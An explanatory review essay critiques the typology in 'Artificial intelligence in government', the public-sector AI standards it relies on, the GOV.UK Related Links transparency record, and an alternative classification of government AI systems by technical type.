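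*Artificial intelligence in government* places GOV.UK Related Links, an easier case, in the advanced, dispersed and low cell. Low divergence is plausible for software that suggests web pages. Dispersed knowledge is also plausible, because the developers understand the system but most visitors have never heard of it, even though the government has published a transparency record for it. Most visitors' lack of objections is weak evidence that they accept the system, since they may not know that an algorithm chose the links. In the paper's first version, the dispersed level also involves exceeding benchmarks for explainability, which does not fit well with the paper's labelling of this system as "complex".

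Both examples are at the advanced level. A system that recommends pages and one that kills people can share a level because fitness is relative to the task. But the paper then says that the two systems differ in their exact operational fitness and in normative divergence. Its own placements put them at the same level of fitness, and the other difference is in epistemic alignment rather than normative divergence.

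### The missing failures

Straub and colleagues assume that every system in the typology has at least basic operational fitness. They reason that governments withdraw systems that lack it, so the space of possible systems excludes them. They acknowledge that many factors influence cancellation, but describe their assumption as broadly in line with a finding by Redden and colleagues that half of the decisions to cancel or pause systems involved concerns about effectiveness.

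Effectiveness was indeed a factor in 31 of the 61 cases, but this doesn't support the assumption, which concerns the share of ineffective systems that governments cancel. Redden and colleagues looked only at systems that governments had stopped or banned, and working out that share would also require counting the ineffective systems still running. The 31 cancellations would be nearly nine in ten if there had been 35 ineffective systems in all, but only one in ten if there had been 310. The study is consistent with both possibilities, and Redden and colleagues stress how hard it is to find out which systems exist.

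Their other numbers count against the assumption. In only 12 of the 61 cases did the system end during development or after a pilot. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. In the remaining 31 (not necessarily the same 31 that raised doubts about effectiveness), the system ended only after governments had started using it, and 18 of those ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Los Angeles police, for example, used the crime prediction system PredPol from 2009 to 2020. A system that a government withdraws may already have affected people for years, and during that time it was part of the space of possible systems.

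The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the first version's criticism that policy debates take for granted that AI systems work, because the typology rests on the same assumption. It has no cell for New York's MyCity chatbot, which gave employers wrong legal advice while in public use, or for any other system that a government runs before establishing that it does its job. A fourth level of operational fitness, for systems in use that miss the basic benchmarks, would cover these systems and bring the number of cells to 36.

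## The standards behind the framework and its use by others

The levels of operational fitness and epistemic alignment depend on "critical benchmarks", while those of normative divergence depend on codified standards and on what affected parties find acceptable. Straub and colleagues expect published standards to help measure all three. In the final version of *Artificial intelligence in government*, each concept is a composite of several measurement scales. To work out a system's operational fitness, an official might test its accuracy by one standard and its robustness by another, then combine the results into a level. The paper gives no rule for combining them, and it does not specify which standards are the "core" ones that a basic system has to meet. It offers 16 instruments as examples, including these ten:

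| Instrument | Concept | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Operational fitness | Technical specification for testing classifiers |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Operational fitness | Technical report on the robustness of neural networks |
| Model cards | Operational fitness | Documentation template |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard | Epistemic alignment | Documentation template |
| IEEE Standard for XAI | Epistemic alignment | Unfinished standard on explainability |
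| IEEE 7001 | Epistemic alignment | Technical standard on transparency |
| Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Normative divergence | Scored questionnaire |
| Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand | Normative divergence | Commitments that agencies sign |
| UK Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker | Normative divergence | Opinion survey |
| EU AI Alliance | Normative divergence | Discussion forum |

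### Instruments and benchmarks

The paper calls all of these measurement standards, but several don't measure anything. The EU AI Alliance is a forum for discussing European policy. A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose and performance, so the performance has to be measured beforehand. The British survey measures public attitudes to data and AI in general, but normative divergence requires the views of the people affected by a particular system. A claimant might well approve of AI in hospitals but object to the software that stopped her payments.

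The list also puts an ISO/IEC report on bias under operational fitness, although the paper treats fairness as a normative concern. An official who followed both classifications would count the same bias twice.

A critical benchmark would be a condition that a system either meets or fails to meet. *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is a good technical document but is far from providing one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A program that flags nothing classifies 950 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. A second program catches 40 of the frauds, but it misses the other ten and wrongly flags 60 honest claims. Its accuracy is only 93%, yet it is obviously more useful.

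ISO/IEC warn that unbalanced data can inflate accuracy in this way. Their specification covers measures that expose the problem, such as recall and precision. Recall is the share of frauds that the program catches, which is 0% for the first program and 80% for the second. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 40% for the second. Under the specification, the choice of measure depends on the use case. It addresses benchmarking only in its annexes, so a department can't use it to decide whether 80% recall is good enough or whether 60 wrongly suspected claimants are too many.

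The paper cites the specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* as a draft, although ISO and IEC had published it in 2022, a year before the paper's final version. In September 2026, BSI's catalogue listed the specification as current but under review. By June that year, its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, had reached the enquiry phase, in which national members comment on a draft. The replacement's wider scope would help because many government systems, including GOV.UK Related Links, recommend things rather than classify them.

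The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has a project on explainable AI that comes closer to what the levels need. It authorised the project in February 2021 as *Standard for XAI* (2021), with an expiry date at the end of 2025. Eight weeks before that date, it authorised the project again as *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The new project is supposed to define what a system must do to count as explainable, and to distinguish partly from fully explainable systems. An official could use that as a benchmark, but no standard had been approved by June 2026.

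IEEE 7001, a completed standard, defines several levels of transparency separately for groups such as users, the general public and accident investigators. This suits epistemic alignment unusually well, since that concept also depends on who knows what. A department would still have to decide which level is critical for each group.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is mandatory for federal departments' automated decision systems, uses numerical cut-offs to assign each system to one of four impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as of May 2026 it has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the 169 available points, determines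 the level, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls in level III, "high impact". If it also earns 62 mitigation points, its risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II.

However, the score measures how much harm a system could do, not its normative divergence. A system that decides asylum claims could have a very high impact while obeying every law and satisfying nearly everyone. Departments also answer the questions themselves, once at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so the first published score comes before anyone can observe how the system behaves in service. They must then review it on a schedule. Rather oddly, departments are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know the answer to a question. On a risk question, a department that has not found out whether its system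 affects disabled people could therefore get a lower score than one that knows it does.

Scores from different years may not be comparable either. An earlier edition from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

Agencies that sign data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* make six commitments and are expected to focus on algorithms that could do serious harm, especially to vulnerable communities. The charter has no scores and deliberately leaves "algorithm" undefined. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* found that many agencies had trouble working out what the charter covered, but recommended more examples instead of a definition. The charter is still in use, and Inland Revenue, the country's tax agency, reported on it in 2025 in its own *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*.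 The Open Government Partnership, an international body that reviews governments' transparency plans, rated New Zealand's 2022–2024 commitment to support the charter as low in ambition, with moderate early results.

Straub and colleagues also looked to the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. The Act became law in 2024 and leaves much of the technical detail for high-risk systems to European standards, which were still being written then.

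Straub and colleagues describe normative divergence as arguably the hardest of their three concepts to standardise, because norms change quickly and depend on context. They accept that it may not be measurable everywhere. They give the example of accountability, which may only make sense for human operators, since a machine is not a legal agent. They suggest starting from global standards and adding local ones, or building global standards into checks that institutions already use. Either approach would be sensible, but both would produce different standards in different places, which would make the scale less useful for comparison.

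The concession should probably extend to the other two concepts. There are many AI standards (the paper refers to a British database of nearly 300), but accuracy is much easier to measure than acceptability, and even for accuracy the standard leaves the user to set the threshold.

### What the Related Links record can settle

GOV.UK Related Links, which Straub et al. rate as advanced, dispersed and low, is a good test of the approach because the government has published a detailed record of it. The record follows the British template in the paper's list, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Sanchez-Graells counted it among the first four records, published in June and July 2022 during a pilot, in *Tech fixes for procurement problems?*.

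The standard has since become mandatory for all government departments, and for other public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public, according to Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* puts the number of records at just over 70 around May 2025, when a new version of the standard appeared. By June 2026, GOV.UK's search index held 155, according to its technical page *Document type*.

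The team behind Related Links had already put its code online. In *Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision making* (2022), the team acknowledged that this was not enough, because some details about the data and the model's assumptions were missing or too technical for ordinary readers.

The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Data Labs (Cabinet Office): Related Links* fills in many of these details. A program called node2vec turns each page into a list of numbers, so that pages with similar places in visitors' journeys get similar lists. The team trains it on the hyperlinks between pages and on three weeks of visitors' movements, ignoring any route between two pages that fewer than five people took. Each page then shows links to the five pages most similar to it. A deny list keeps out unsuitable suggestions, such as air accident reports. Every visitor sees the same links,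 and the software replaces them every three weeks without human approval.

This is a lot of information, but not enough to assign a level of operational fitness. The software clearly outperforms its predecessors in quantity, since it covers nearly all of GOV.UK's roughly 600,000 pages, while staff had chosen links by hand for about 2,000. (The record also has 98% of pages lacking links beforehand, but these numbers imply 99.7%.) Quality is harder to judge. People click on a related link in about 5% of visits to a content page, but the record has no target for this rate and no comparison with links that staff chose. A low rate might be a good sign, since a visitor who has found the answer has no reason to click. An "advanced" rating would also need evidence on usability and reliability, and the record has no measurements of either.

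The record is more useful for assessing epistemic alignment. If the critical benchmark for transparency is a published record in the official format, Related Links meets it and rates at least "nominal". Whether it rates "dispersed" depends on how far the information exceeds the benchmark and who knows about it, and readers can't tell from a web page how many visitors have read it.

Straub and colleagues warn that a system can align fully with a transparency standard that is deficient or out of date. The record illustrates this problem, since its entry for the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the tool, is "n/a". It provides email addresses for questions, but contains more information about the training data than about who is in charge.

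For normative divergence, the record describes safeguards: visitors can report a problem on any page, publishers change links by hand two or three times a month, and a data protection assessment of GOV.UK's web analytics covers the data. But without a survey of visitors or a count of complaints, the "low" rating is the authors' judgement, though a very plausible one.

### Citations and uses

*Artificial intelligence in government* had 73 citations by July 2026, but that count is a poor guide to whether anyone uses the framework, since a citation can be anything from a passing mention to an attempt to measure real systems. In April 2024 the tracking service Altmetric listed one policy document that cited the paper, and it came from the Alan Turing Institute, where the authors worked.

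Two of the authors, Straub and Bright, promoted the vocabulary in *Unite the study of AI in government* (2024), a two-page opinion column in *AI & Society*. They called for a shared glossary, concepts with several dimensions and an accepted typology. They gave the three concepts as examples and wanted to connect new metrics to legal frameworks. They also cited a survey in which 22% of British public sector professionals were actively using generative AI, and argued that the EU's AI Act probably underestimates the risks of large language models.

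The column has no new data and doesn't apply the concepts to a system. The field lacks an accepted typology, and Straub and Bright don't present theirs as one. They expect a unified framework to need input from several disciplines. This is reasonable, but it means they are asking others to take up the work, and the column gives no evidence that anyone has.

Rystrøm and colleagues (2026) cite the article once, in passing, to support a remark about the growing prominence of general-purpose systems. They do not use its three concepts, but their paper is relevant because it addresses the same complaint about loose vocabulary and proposes a very different remedy.

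### Classifying by technical type

Rystrøm and colleagues propose that researchers should distinguish two systems whenever a technical difference between them changes their implications for public values, such as accountability or citizens' ability to contest a decision. This gives them five types:

- **Hand-coded** systems follow rules that people wrote.
- **Glass-box** systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them.
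- **Black-box** systems learn rules that even experts can't meaningfully inspect.
- **General-purpose** systems, such as large language models, are black boxes that a developer trains broadly and others then adapt to particular tasks.
- **Agentic** systems pursue goals over many steps and act on their surroundings.

To find out whether the field needs this, they coded 91 papers, drawn from the most-cited of each year from 2019 to 2025 in public administration and digital government journals. They could not determine which type of system 50 of the papers (55%) studied. They also found that 31% motivated their work with a different type of system from the one they studied, and that 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence supported. Only 11 papers studied general-purpose systems, and none studied agentic ones.

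A second coder checked the flags for these errors and could remove flags but not add them, which should make the figures conservative. However, the definition behind the headline figure of 55% is inconsistent. The main text counts a paper as underspecified if any of its descriptions of the studied system is too vague, while an appendix counts it only if all of them are. The first rule is easier to meet, so it could give a higher figure.

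Rystrøm and colleagues also argue that no existing classification suits public administration. They say that some group very different systems together, some make distinctions that don't matter for governance, and some confuse what a system does with how it works. Their examples include the OECD's framework and the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. They don't mention Straub and colleagues' typology in this discussion, so the criticism shouldn't be presented as aimed at it. The article doesn't list the 91 coded papers, and its passing citation of *Artificial intelligence in government* doesn't show that the paper was among them.

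Their test reveals a difference that the three concepts miss. A department might have two systems that sort letters from citizens, one trained on its own data and the other built on a language model that it rents from a company. If both were accurate, well documented and uncontroversial, they would fall in the same cell of Straub and colleagues' typology. But if the second started making mistakes, the department might be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the company's model or in its own instructions, and it couldn't retrain the model. Rystrøm and colleagues also point out that departments may be tempted to trust a supplier's general benchmarks instead of testing the system on the local task. Officials would have to supervise an agent's actions as they happen, because checking the final result could be too late.

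Straub and colleagues distinguish complex models from simple ones when they place their examples, which roughly matches the line between black-box and glass-box systems. But model complexity is not one of their dimensions, and the distinction doesn't separate a small neural network from a rented language model.

New Zealand's charter rests on nearly the opposite view, that the risks of algorithms are "largely unrelated" to their type. This view is partly right, since Australia's Robodebt did enormous damage with simple arithmetic. A technical type describes what people could do with a system, such as inspect it or retrain it, but not whether they have done so. One of Rystrøm and colleagues' glass-box examples is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can see which facts about a family raise its score. That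 doesn't establish whether the scores are accurate, whether the families know about them, or whether they find them acceptable, which are the questions the three concepts cover.

Technical type is much easier to determine, however, because researchers can usually answer Rystrøm and colleagues' four questions about it from public information. The record for Related Links lists node2vec and the government as the tool's developer, which is enough to classify it as a black-box system, even though the record leaves most of the three levels open. The label isn't very informative on its own. It puts the software that suggests pages on GOV.UK in the same category as Rystrøm and colleagues' example, a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges.
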